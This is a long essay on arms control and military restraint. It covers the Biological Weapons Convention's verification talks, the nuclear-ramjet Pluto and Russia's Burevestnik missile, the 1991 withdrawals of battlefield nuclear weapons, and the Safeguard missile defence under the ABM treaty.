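The Soviet programme also had domestic supporters. Former participants say that leading scientists, notably Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that new methods in biology would produce much better weapons. Military money was also a way to rebuild Soviet biology, which Stalin had badly damaged by supporting the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

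It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. Most of the inside accounts come from people who worked for Biopreparat, and even its managers were not cleared to know why the top leadership made its decisions. Disbelief probably does not explain everything, though. If the Soviet government had only wanted insurance against American cheating, it could have kept its existing weapons. Instead it spent nearly two decades trying to develop new ones, which suggests that it valued the weapons for themselves.

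If Soviet disbelief did matter, inspectors in the United States could have helped by showing Soviet leaders that the American programme had ended. American officials seem to have overlooked this. They thought of verification as a way to catch the Soviet Union cheating, and did not much mind if it cheated with a weapon they considered useless. They had judged the weapon by what it would add to their own arsenal. The Soviet Union judged it differently, and the treaty gave neither side a way to find out what the other was doing.

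Regis called Nixon's decision naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Tucker replied that this was too harsh, because many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. His claim is plausible but hard to test, since other countries may have decided against these weapons because they also saw little use for them. Regis's criticism applies more to the treaty than to the renunciation. The United States lost little by destroying weapons it did not need, and the Soviet Union had a programme before Nixon acted.

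### The attempts to add verification

After the Soviet programme came to light, the convention's members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials doubted it would catch cheats and feared it would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information.

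The second fear fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. The United States had secrets to protect partly because Kissinger had left room for research. That September, *New York Times* journalists described classified American projects that the government considered defensive but critics thought came close to breaking the convention.

Imperfect inspections can still be informative, though it was reasonable to doubt that they would catch cheats. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work, and the experts left convinced that the hosts were lying.

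Serious talks on verification did not resume for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. Its mandate extends to "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026).

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks were further from success than this figure suggests, because the group works by consensus and no country is committed to any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the wording on whether verification measures could be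 legally binding.

The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, along with new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, but it would not start inspections even if the members agreed to all of it. The chair warned that some decisions might have to wait until the 2032 review conference unless the members found a way to put them into effect at the one in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

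The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end four days later. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years but still had no way to verify compliance. He also warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If he is right, the weapons are getting cheaper, and some governments that once thought them not worth the cost may reconsider.

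## The nuclear-powered cruise missile, cancelled in 1964 and revived by Russia

From 1957 to 1964 the United States worked on a cruise missile with a nuclear reactor in its engine. The project, called Pluto, met its technical goals, and the government cancelled it about six weeks after its most successful test. Some writers cite it as a weapon nobody needed, others as one the United States gave up because it was too dangerous. Russia announced its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, in 2018, and says that one flew for 15 hours in October 2025.

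### How Pluto worked

Pluto's engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on the missile's own speed to force air in at the front. The engine heats the air, which expands and rushes out of the back. Most ramjets heat the air by burning fuel, which runs out. Pluto would have used a reactor instead, so its range would have been almost unlimited. According to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), which hosted the tests, rockets would have launched the missile and the reactor would have taken over once it was far from populated areas.

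The designers wanted the missile to fly at three times the speed of sound, or about 2,300 miles per hour, as low as 500 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) reported that it could fly for at least 24 hours before heat and radiation began to damage its parts. In that time it would cover 55,000 miles, more than twice the distance around the Earth, so it could approach a target from any direction. It could carry more than 50,000 pounds of nuclear weapons, and commanders could call it off after launch.

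The reactor had to be small enough to fly and run at about 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, which is too hot for most metals, so the engineers used a ceramic, beryllium oxide. It was brittle, and it let some radioactive particles escape into the air passing through the reactor. Because the missile had no crew, it needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding, enough to protect its electronics and weapons but not people on the ground. A nuclear-powered aircraft that the United States had also worked on needed more than 100,000 pounds.

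The first engine ran for a few seconds on 14 May 1961, mounted on a railway car in Nevada. In May 1964 an improved version, Tory II-C, ran at full power for five minutes. It produced 513 megawatts, equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. The engineers never flew a complete missile, but they imitated supersonic flight on the ground by blowing about a ton of air per second through tanks of heated steel balls and into the engine.

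### Why the United States cancelled it

The successful test forced the Pentagon to make a decision it had been putting off. It wanted to keep studying the engine for about $20 million a year without committing to a weapon. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had lost patience and wanted the Pentagon either to decide within a year to flight-test the engine or to end the project. Flight tests would have cost between $200 million and $500 million.

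In June 1964 the House Appropriations Committee cut the Atomic Energy Commission's original $8 million request for Pluto to $1 million, just enough to mothball the project. The committee reasoned that further development was unnecessary because the engine plainly worked and the military had stated no requirement for it. The commission and the Air Force cancelled Pluto on 1 July, after spending $260 million.

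The United States had no requirement for Pluto because it already had ballistic missiles that could destroy the same targets. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected land-based and submarine missiles to remain invulnerable for a long time, and generally considered new strategic weapons wasteful. A ballistic missile could also reach another continent in about half an hour, while Pluto would have needed more than two hours to fly 5,000 miles.

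It is less clear whether ballistic missiles were also cheaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which strongly supported Pluto, estimated that 100 of the missiles would cost less than $1 billion and have more striking power than all 950 Minuteman missiles then in service or on order. That was probably optimistic for a missile that had never flown. Even if it was right, the United States was already paying for the Minutemen, and a second force aimed at the same targets would have added little.

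The missile also endangered people who were not its targets. The Nevada National Security Site says that it would have deafened, flattened and irradiated people along its path before it dropped a bomb, and that some in the military worried about allied countries. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that officials considered the weapon too provocative. A flight test would have sent up a hot, lightly shielded reactor that might crash or stray over a town. The magazine reported that engineers had reduced the leak of radioactive particles to a level that posed no hazard to people below, but that would not have helped in a crash.

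CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* attributes the cancellation to these environmental and safety concerns. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas also lists nuclear ramjet missiles among the technologies that the United States declined to pursue because of risks and treaty commitments. He warns that people looking back on such decisions tend to assume the technology never worked, and so overlook cases of restraint.

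The warning is fair, and Pluto's engine did work. But the Appropriations Committee objected in 1964 that the missile was not worth having even if it worked. Treaties explain little about the cancellation, because the partial test ban of 1963 covered nuclear explosions, not reactors, and no other treaty restricted Pluto. Treaties mattered more for space-based missile defences, which are also on Maas's list.

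The danger would probably not have stopped Pluto if the United States had needed it. The country had exploded about 200 nuclear weapons in the open air by 1963, and in the 1960s it routinely flew bombers carrying hydrogen bombs near and over allied countries. One of these bombers broke up over Spain in 1966 and scattered plutonium on farmland. Even a safe Pluto would have been a slower way to destroy targets that ballistic missiles already covered.

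Pluto was therefore mainly a case of obsolescence, although the danger made the decision easier. Like the German saw-edged bayonet, Pluto put its owner's own side at risk, so the United States could count the danger to its people and allies against the missile without giving up anything for the sake of others.

### Why Russia took up the idea

Pluto's supporters argued that a successful defence against ballistic missiles would not stop a missile that flew low and came from an unexpected direction. Nobody had such a defence in 1964, so the argument did not persuade McNamara, but it became stronger with time.

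In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had tightly limited defences against long-range missiles, and began to build such defences. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, which gives the official Russian account, work on Burevestnik started after the American decision to withdraw. President Putin gave the same account when he announced Burevestnik and several other new weapons in March 2018. TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* quotes him asking what Russia had done about American missile defence "apart from protests and warnings".

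A countermeasure can raise the added value of a weapon that evades it. American interceptors are designed to hit warheads in space, on a path that radar can track for many minutes. A cruise missile stays below the radar's horizon for most of its flight. CSIS puts a ground radar's typical detection range at about 25 miles, so defenders get little more than two minutes' warning if the missile is heading for the radar itself.

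American defences were small when Putin gave his speech, though. The United States had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and an arms control treaty, New START, allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* says these defences would not be effective against an arsenal of that size. Russia's stated worry was that the United States might destroy most of the arsenal in a first strike and then shoot down what was left. If a first strike destroyed 90% of the warheads, Russia would have 155. Even if all 44 interceptors hit, they would stop fewer than a third of those. The worry makes sense only if Russia expected the United States to build many more interceptors.

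CSIS doubts that missile defence was the root cause. It notes that the United States meant its interceptors for countries such as North Korea. It also notes that in 2001 Putin said the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not threaten Russia, because Russia could already overcome missile defences. His statement is evidence against missile defence as the cause, but it is not conclusive. He was trying to maintain good relations with Washington in 2001, and a government that needs fifteen years to develop a weapon has to plan for defences that do not exist yet. In 2025 the United States announced Golden Dome, a much more ambitious defence aimed partly at Russia.

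Other motives are plausible. Starchak (2026), in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization*, argues that Putin mainly wants to make the nuclear threat to the West more convincing. Lewis and Eveleth (2024), in *Busting the Burevestnik*, discuss whether bureaucratic politics could be driving the programme. Missile defence could have justified the project while prestige and institutional interests sustained it through years of failure.

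Russia also had less reason than the United States to worry about the danger. A missile launched from northern Russia can fly over the Arctic and the oceans without crossing an ally's territory. Russia can test the missile on Novaya Zemlya, a thinly populated Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union exploded its largest hydrogen bomb.

### Tests, an accident and a long flight

By 2019 Russia had tested Burevestnik at least 13 times, with only two partial successes, according to American intelligence and Western analysts cited in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

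On 8 August 2019 a prototype exploded on an offshore platform near Nyonoksa, a testing site on the White Sea. The explosion killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Two more people, reportedly from the military, died later, probably of radiation sickness. Radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk rose sharply for a time. That October, Thomas DiNanno, an American diplomat, said the crew had been recovering a missile from the seabed after an earlier failed test. Russia has never confirmed which weapon was involved.

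*Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that the missile made its first long flight on 21 October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that it had covered 14,000 kilometres (about 8,700 miles) in 15 hours. Norway's military intelligence confirmed that a flight took place, but the Russian defence ministry released no footage, and Gerasimov is the only source for the distance and duration.

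If his figures are right, the missile averaged about 580 miles per hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. According to the magazine's account of Pluto, a nuclear ramjet needs to fly at around Mach 3, so Burevestnik presumably has a different kind of engine. It may also leak less radiation. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that he knew of no monitoring network that had detected radiation after the flights from Novaya Zemlya. He added that the missile could still leave a trail, since detection depends partly on the wind.

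Russia does not seem to have deployed Burevestnik as of August 2026. In 2024, researchers found a probable launch site next to a nuclear warhead storage facility about 300 miles north of Moscow. At the end of 2025, Putin said Russia would keep developing the missile, and in May 2026 he said the work was in its final stage.

In August 2026 Russia appeared to be preparing for more test flights. Nilsen reported in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026) that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, had arrived on Novaya Zemlya, and that ships had taken up positions on either side of the archipelago. Iversen thought that everything was in place for the tests and that the ships' first outing had been a rehearsal.

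### What it adds to Russia's arsenal

After the long flight, Putin told the armed forces to decide what class of weapon Burevestnik was and to "identify possible modes of employment". So Russia had built and tested the missile before settling what it was for. Congress had refused to pay for Pluto because of similar doubts about its purpose.

CSIS concludes that Burevestnik does not change the balance between Russia and the United States, because Russia's ballistic missiles and other nuclear weapons can already reach the United States. Burevestnik is also very slow. The table compares rough flight times over 5,000 miles, using Pluto's planned speed and the average speed that Gerasimov's figures imply for Burevestnik.

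| Weapon | Average speed | Time to fly 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | about 10,000 mph | about 30 minutes |
| Pluto | 2,300 mph | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Burevestnik | 580 mph | 8 hours 40 minutes |

A missile that takes most of a working day to arrive is no use for a surprise attack on American missiles, which could launch long before it got there. It could be used to retaliate by destroying cities after a war had begun. But fighters and air defence missiles can shoot it down if they find it, and defenders in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea have shot down many ordinary cruise missiles. Flying around the radars would make it harder to find but add hours to the flight.

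The best argument for Burevestnik is that it could get around an American defence that stopped most ballistic missiles, if the United States ever built one. Even then, Burevestnik would have to compete with cheaper options, such as adding warheads and decoys to existing missiles, and with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing for the same purpose. CSIS does not expect Golden Dome to be close to impenetrable. Burevestnik therefore probably adds little, though Putin may benefit politically from frightening people with it.

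### An idea that nobody had banned

No agreement prevented Russia from reviving the idea. The United States had cancelled Pluto on its own, without asking the Soviet Union for a matching promise. The later New START treaty would not have covered Burevestnik either, according to CSIS, because the missile did not fit its definitions of strategic weapons. That treaty expired in February 2026.

The technical knowledge also survived. In the month of the cancellation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a reactor 4.7 feet wide and 8.5 feet long could power a missile, and that beryllium oxide could withstand the heat. Russia still had to design its own reactor and engine, and its long run of failures suggests that this was hard, but it knew from the start that a reactor could power a missile. The Chemical Weapons Convention made starting again harder by requiring members to destroy or convert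 their production plants, though it couldn't remove chemists' knowledge either.

Russia revived the weapon because the outlook for ballistic missiles had changed. The nuclear-powered cruise missile had seemed redundant in 1964, but it had a possible use again once Russia had reason to think that American defences might eventually stop ballistic missiles. Better defences do not always have this effect. When the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States responded by putting several warheads on each ballistic missile and did not revive Pluto. The additional warheads were cheaper, and Pluto would still have had to fly a reactor over allied countries.

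## Battlefield nuclear weapons, replaced by precise conventional ones and withdrawn by matching pledges

While engineers were testing Pluto, the US Army was buying thousands of much smaller nuclear weapons to use against enemy troops. By 1991 accurate conventional weapons could do many of the same jobs. That autumn Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each pledged to withdraw nearly all such weapons from their armies and navies, without a treaty or inspections. Russia has kept far more of them than the United States has, and the Pentagon now wants new ones.

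Specialists call battlefield nuclear weapons tactical or non-strategic. They usually have a shorter range and less explosive power, or yield, than the strategic weapons meant for an enemy's homeland, though no agreed line separates the two. Yield is measured in tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's was about 15,000 tons.

### What the Army bought

NATO expected Soviet forces to outnumber its own in Europe, and nuclear weapons cost less than raising more divisions. The arms-control advocate Joe Cirincione writes in nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026) that in the 1950s military leaders came to see nuclear weapons as usable in battle, not only as a last resort.

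| Weapon | In service | Range | Yield (tons of TNT) | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 mm atomic cannon | 1953–63 | about 20 miles | 15,000 | 20 guns |
| 8-inch artillery shell | 1957–92 | about 11 miles | up to 40,000 | about 2,000 |
| Davy Crockett | 1961–71 | 1.25 or 2.5 miles | 10–20 | about 2,100 |
| 155 mm artillery shell | 1963–92 | about 9 miles | 72 | about 1,000 |
| Portable demolition charge | 1964–89 | placed by hand | 10–1,000 | about 300 |

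The atomic cannon weighed over 80 tons, and moving it took two tractors. It fired a live nuclear shell only once, in Nevada in May 1953. Later nuclear shells fit ordinary howitzers, so the Army no longer needed a special gun.

Davy Crockett was a recoilless gun that a small crew could fire from a jeep or a tripod. The lighter version weighed 108.5 pounds unloaded. The crew fired a spotting round to check their aim, then launched a 76-pound nuclear projectile. Soldiers could also carry the portable demolition charge, which weighed about 150 pounds in its case. They were to use it on bridges, tunnels and mountain passes in the path of a Soviet advance.

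The Army had nuclear rockets and missiles too, and the other services had nuclear bombs, torpedoes and depth charges. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at around 7,300 in 1971.

### Why officers lost interest

Davy Crockett's radiation would probably have killed anyone in the open within about a quarter of a mile. Its crew could fire much farther than that, so the common claim that the weapon would have killed them is exaggerated. But it was inaccurate, other friendly troops might be closer to the target, and the wind could carry fallout back.

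The people NATO was defending were in more danger than the crews. A shell with a range of 11 miles, fired from West Germany at an invading army, would most likely explode in West Germany. In a 1955 exercise called Carte Blanche, NATO air forces simulated more than 300 nuclear strikes, mostly on German soil, and planners estimated that 1.7 million Germans would have died.

Battlefield nuclear weapons were also difficult to command. Only the president could authorise a nuclear attack, and Army planners expected a request from the front to take about a day to go up the chain of command and back. By then the target might have moved, or the enemy might have overrun the guns. Letting local commanders decide would have avoided the delay, but it would also have let junior officers start a nuclear war. An American general later said that the Army had withdrawn Davy Crockett partly out of fear that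 a sergeant would start one.

The Soviet Union had its own battlefield nuclear weapons and could respond to a nuclear strike with another. Nobody knew how either side would stop once that exchange began. In Proud Prophet, a large American war game in 1983, limited nuclear strikes reportedly led to an all-out exchange. One game is weak evidence, but officers had no real war to learn from in which both sides had used nuclear weapons.

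Meanwhile, conventional weapons were becoming much more accurate. The distance at which an explosion destroys a given target grows with the cube root of its yield, so a weapon that lands 20 times closer needs 20³, or 8,000, times less explosive. If a shell that typically misses by 200 yards needs a yield of 1,000 tons to destroy a bunker, a bomb that misses by 10 yards needs an eighth of a ton, less than an ordinary 1,000-pound bomb contains.

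Between 1965 and 1968, American pilots flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam without destroying it. In May 1972, 14 aircraft brought down a span, mainly with laser-guided bombs.

The arithmetic works best for a single target whose position is known. A division of tanks spread over many miles is harder to destroy, even with nuclear weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff study what a nuclear attack on Iraqi forces would require. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging even one Iraqi division in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and that this confirmed any doubts he had about their practicality.

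Precision only partly explains the withdrawal. The Army introduced a new nuclear 8-inch shell in 1981 and was developing a new 155 mm one until 1990, long after the first laser-guided bombs. Powell had already proposed scrapping nuclear artillery, arguing that accurate conventional weapons had made it irrelevant, but Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his civilian staff turned him down. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe probably did more than precision to change their minds, because short-range weapons in Germany could hit only Germans, Poles and Czechs, whom NATO no longer had any reason to attack.

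### The pledges of autumn 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but it weakened the central government, and most of the Soviet republics soon declared independence. Thousands of small nuclear warheads were spread among these republics. American officials worried that a republic might keep some, or that thieves or mutinous soldiers might take them.

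Bush announced his withdrawals on 27 September, after about three weeks of planning, and Gorbachev replied on 5 October.

| Weapons | Bush's announcement | Gorbachev's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Withdraw and destroy all | Destroy all |
| Nuclear land mines | None left in service | Destroy all |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some and store the rest |
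| Air-defence warheads | None left in service | Move to central stores and destroy some |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Not included | Offered to move them to stores if the United States did the same |

These were reciprocal unilateral steps, the method Schelling had described in 1960 and that rival AI companies might also use. Bush asked the Soviet Union to match him, but his main withdrawals did not depend on its answer. NATO separately decided that October to cut its stock of American bombs in Europe by about half.

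A treaty on battlefield weapons would have taken too long. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, their treaty on long-range weapons, in July 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. A battlefield treaty would have been harder to write, because inspectors would have had to count warheads small enough to fit in a car. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, before its parliament could have ratified one.

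Only a few people on each side prepared the announcements. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, by Sokov and Potter, cites Susan Koch's account that the State Department was left out until the last moment. According to the paper, a small team from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries drafted Moscow's reply, and the team was kept small for reasons much like Washington's.

In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin confirmed the pledges on behalf of the new Russian state and somewhat expanded them. By early May, Russia had brought all the tactical warheads back from the other former Soviet republics. Ukraine had briefly stopped its shipments in March, which suggests that the withdrawal might have been much harder a year or two later.

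The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, says the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons in total, and calls this the deepest cut ever made in nuclear arsenals. Most of the weapons were Soviet, so Gorbachev's government gave up a great deal, but it was struggling to guard these warheads and might have lost them.

### How far each side kept its word

The United States had brought its weapons home from Army units and ships by July 1992, and it dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. It stored some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, as Bush's pledge allowed. Sokov and Potter say that Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping these warheads, and that the government did not decide to retire them until its 2010 nuclear review.

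Russia's record is harder to judge. The pledges were not legally binding and included no means of verification, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers compliance difficult to establish. For years, American intelligence agencies have estimated Russia's stock at between 1,000 and 2,000 battlefield warheads, a range so wide that they could miss a change of several hundred.

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the stock at about 1,794 as of March 2026, with low confidence in the exact figure.

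| Russian non-strategic warheads | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Navy | 767 |
| Air force | 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defence | 307 |
| Ground-launched missiles | 232 |
| Total | 1,794 |

Russia has clearly destroyed many thousands of weapons, since most estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 are well above 10,000. Its remaining naval and air-defence warheads are not evidence that it broke its pledges, because Gorbachev promised to destroy only some of the Soviet warheads of those types. Kristensen and colleagues have also seen no sign that Russia normally keeps non-strategic warheads on their launchers.

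The 232 warheads for ground-launched missiles are harder to reconcile with Gorbachev's pledges, because he promised to destroy every warhead for tactical missiles. Many of the 232 are for the Iskander, a missile with a range of about 220 miles that entered service in the 2000s. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges on ground forces. Russian officials replied that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

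The State Department's list of Russian non-strategic weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, does not include artillery shells. The list is not meant to be complete, but if the omission is accurate, Russia gave up its nuclear shells and kept nuclear missiles, although it had promised to destroy both. Schelling expected simple limits to hold better than complicated ones, but that does not explain the difference, because "destroy all" was equally simple for both weapons. Russia probably kept the missiles because they were more useful. They can reach airfields and headquarters far behind the front, whereas a nuclear shell explodes close to the army that fires it.

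### Why Russia kept more

NATO acquired battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s to make up for a weaker army. In the 1990s Russia became the weaker side, as its conventional forces shrank and decayed while NATO took in new members and its weapons became more accurate. Kristensen and colleagues say that Russia now keeps its battlefield nuclear weapons to offset stronger NATO and American forces. These weapons were more useful to Russia than to NATO because Russia's conventional alternatives were worse.

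Russia has other motives for keeping its non-strategic weapons. Many of its possible targets are near its borders, so it does not need intercontinental missiles to reach them. It also seems to want a counter to China's growing conventional forces. And it wants to match the combined arsenals of the United States, Britain and France, which would be difficult without the non-strategic weapons because they make up about 40% of its stockpile.

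The earlier game suggests why matching pledges could not hold Russia to more. Suppose the weapon again costs 3 and adds a value of 2 for the United States and 5 for Russia. Russia then gains 2 by keeping it. The United States would lose 1 by rebuilding its own, so Russia has little reason to expect it to do so. The sanction Schelling relied on was therefore weak.

NATO's behaviour probably confirmed this for Russia. In 2010 the alliance declared that further cuts must take account of Russia's larger stock. The Federation of American Scientists then pointed out, in *Publication: US Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, that NATO had just spent a decade making large cuts regardless. The United States had 150 to 200 bombs in Europe at the time.

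The United States now has about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, out of a total stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads of all kinds, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations places them at six sites and describes the B61 bomb as the last American tactical nuclear weapon. Including those stored at home, the United States probably has around 200 tactical weapons. Russia has about ten times as many, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

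Russia has not been building up its stock, however. In 2020 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, predicted significant growth over the decade. Its estimate in March 2026 was "up to 2,000" weapons, the same as in 2018. But Kristensen and colleagues expect Russia's heavy conventional losses in Ukraine to make these weapons at least as important to it as before.

### Back to Belarus

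Russia withdrew its tactical warheads from Belarus in 1992, but in 2023 President Putin announced that he would station some there again. Russia has supplied Iskander launchers, and Putin said it had refitted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Satellite images show a Cold War weapons depot near Asipovichy with four new layers of fencing, air defences and a rail line that was almost finished in March 2026.

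The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2024 that his country was hosting "dozens" of Russian warheads. A report summarised by Exchange Monitor also describes Russia moving such weapons into Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues find no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived by March 2026. Their caution seems right, since the Russian and Belarusian leaders both gain from the claim whether or not it is true, and builders were still working on the depot's loading platform more than a year after Lukashenko spoke.

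The warheads would add little military value in Belarus, because Russia can already reach the same NATO countries from its own territory. The deployment still reverses what Russia did in 1992. Russia did not have to withdraw from any agreement first, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice before it could build battleships again.

### New American weapons

The United States also plans to put nuclear cruise missiles back on Navy vessels by 2032, more than forty years after Bush withdrew them. The first Trump administration proposed the new missile in 2018, and Congress kept funding it when President Biden tried to cancel it.

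The Senate Armed Services Committee has since gone further. Its defence bill would authorise two more theatre-range nuclear weapons, according to Donlevy's *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that one would be launched from the air and the other from the ground. A ground-launched weapon would undo the part of Bush's pledge that the Army had found easiest to accept.

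Precise conventional bombs can still destroy the same targets as small nuclear ones, so the case for the nuclear ones rests on deterring escalation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that a review of nuclear strategy was looking for "rationally employable, limited options". He worries that if an enemy used one or two small nuclear weapons, a president whose only reply was a catastrophic one might not reply at all. A conventional reply might not convince the enemy that using more nuclear weapons would be answered with more.

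Donlevy, who works for an arms-control advocacy group, says China's nuclear build-up is the main impetus. China has about 620 warheads, far fewer than the United States, but a war in the western Pacific would be fought close to China's coast. If American planners doubt they could win there with conventional forces, their position is closer to NATO's in the 1950s than to NATO's in 1991.

Donlevy doubts that a nuclear war could be kept limited, and fears that weapons that seem more usable would make a president more likely to start one. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*, that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans.

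Even if Colby's argument is right, the case for the new weapons depends on what they would add to those the United States already has. It has the B61 bomb and a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and a new air-launched cruise missile is entering full production. A sea-launched cruise missile would have some advantages over these, since it would need no foreign airfield and firing it would not look like the start of an all-out attack, as launching a ballistic missile might. The two weapons in the Senate bill are harder to justify, particularly the ground-launched one, because an Asian ally would probably have to agree to host it.

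## Two missile systems, one closed as useless and one removed by treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 2,692 missiles under inspection, unlike the withdrawals of 1991, which nobody inspected. Most of the missiles were modern, and both governments still wanted them. An older treaty had allowed the United States to keep one missile defence site, called Safeguard, but the House of Representatives voted to close it within days of its becoming fully operational. Both kinds of weapon have since come back, the missiles almost as soon as their treaty ended and missile defence after decades.

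### How Safeguard worked

The Army built Safeguard in North Dakota to protect nearby silos of the Minuteman, the main American intercontinental ballistic missile. *SAFEGUARD* (Bowen, 2004) describes how it would have met an attack. A radar in a 128-foot building would detect warheads coming over the Arctic. A second, the Missile Site Radar, would track them and guide the interceptors. Thirty Spartan interceptors, with a range of about 465 miles, would set off 5-megaton nuclear warheads above the atmosphere. Seventy smaller, faster Sprints would attack whatever got through, within about 25 miles of their launchers. By then the air would have slowed any light decoys, making the real warheads easier to pick out.

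President Nixon had announced a much larger system in March 1969. He wanted four sites near Minuteman fields and eight others, mainly to protect the population from a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The Senate nearly stopped the plan that August, when a key vote split 50 to 50 and the vice president broke the tie. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010) gives the planned numbers of interceptors, which later treaty limits cut sharply.

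| Version of the system | Sites | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon's full plan | 12 | about 900 |
| The part defending Minuteman fields | 4 | 384 |
| Most the 1972 treaty allowed | 2 | 200 |
| Most the 1974 protocol allowed | 1 | 100 |

### One hundred interceptors

If every interceptor destroys one warhead, an attacker can use up all 100 with 100 single-warhead missiles, or with 34 missiles that carry three warheads each. Some versions of the Soviet SS-18, which entered service in the mid-1970s, carried ten warheads, so ten of those missiles would be enough. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each warhead to be safe, five missiles would be enough. A Spartan might destroy several warheads that were close together, but the attacker could spread them out.

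Silos are easier to defend than cities because the defenders can abandon some silos to save others. The North Dakota field had 150 Minuteman missiles. If the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at each silo, the defenders could use their 100 interceptors to stop the warheads heading for 50 of them. Even if every interceptor worked, that would save only 5% of the 1,000 American Minutemen. In 1970 Kissinger told Nixon about an Army analysis in which the first two sites together saved only 20 Minutemen from an all-out attack.

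The Soviet Union could also have attacked the radars. All 100 interceptors depended on a single Missile Site Radar, so they would be useless if one warhead destroyed it. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could also blind it to part of the sky. The Army had asked for two such radars at each site, far enough apart to see from different angles, but did not get them. One radar had been reasonable in an earlier design meant for a handful of Chinese missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) did not cause this weakness, since it allowed two large radars and eighteen smaller ones at a missile field.

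### What the treaty contributed

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory. Each country could have one site around its capital and another at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Neither could develop interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. A protocol signed in 1974 cut the limit to one site per country.

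The main argument for the treaty was that a defence would make the other side build more missiles. Warheads were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so both countries would spend more and neither would be safer. Critics of missile defence also feared that a country with a good defence would be more tempted to strike first, because it would have to stop only the enemy missiles that survived its attack.

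The treaty had no inspectors, so each side relied on its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites were good enough because a missile defence needs enormous radars, which take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

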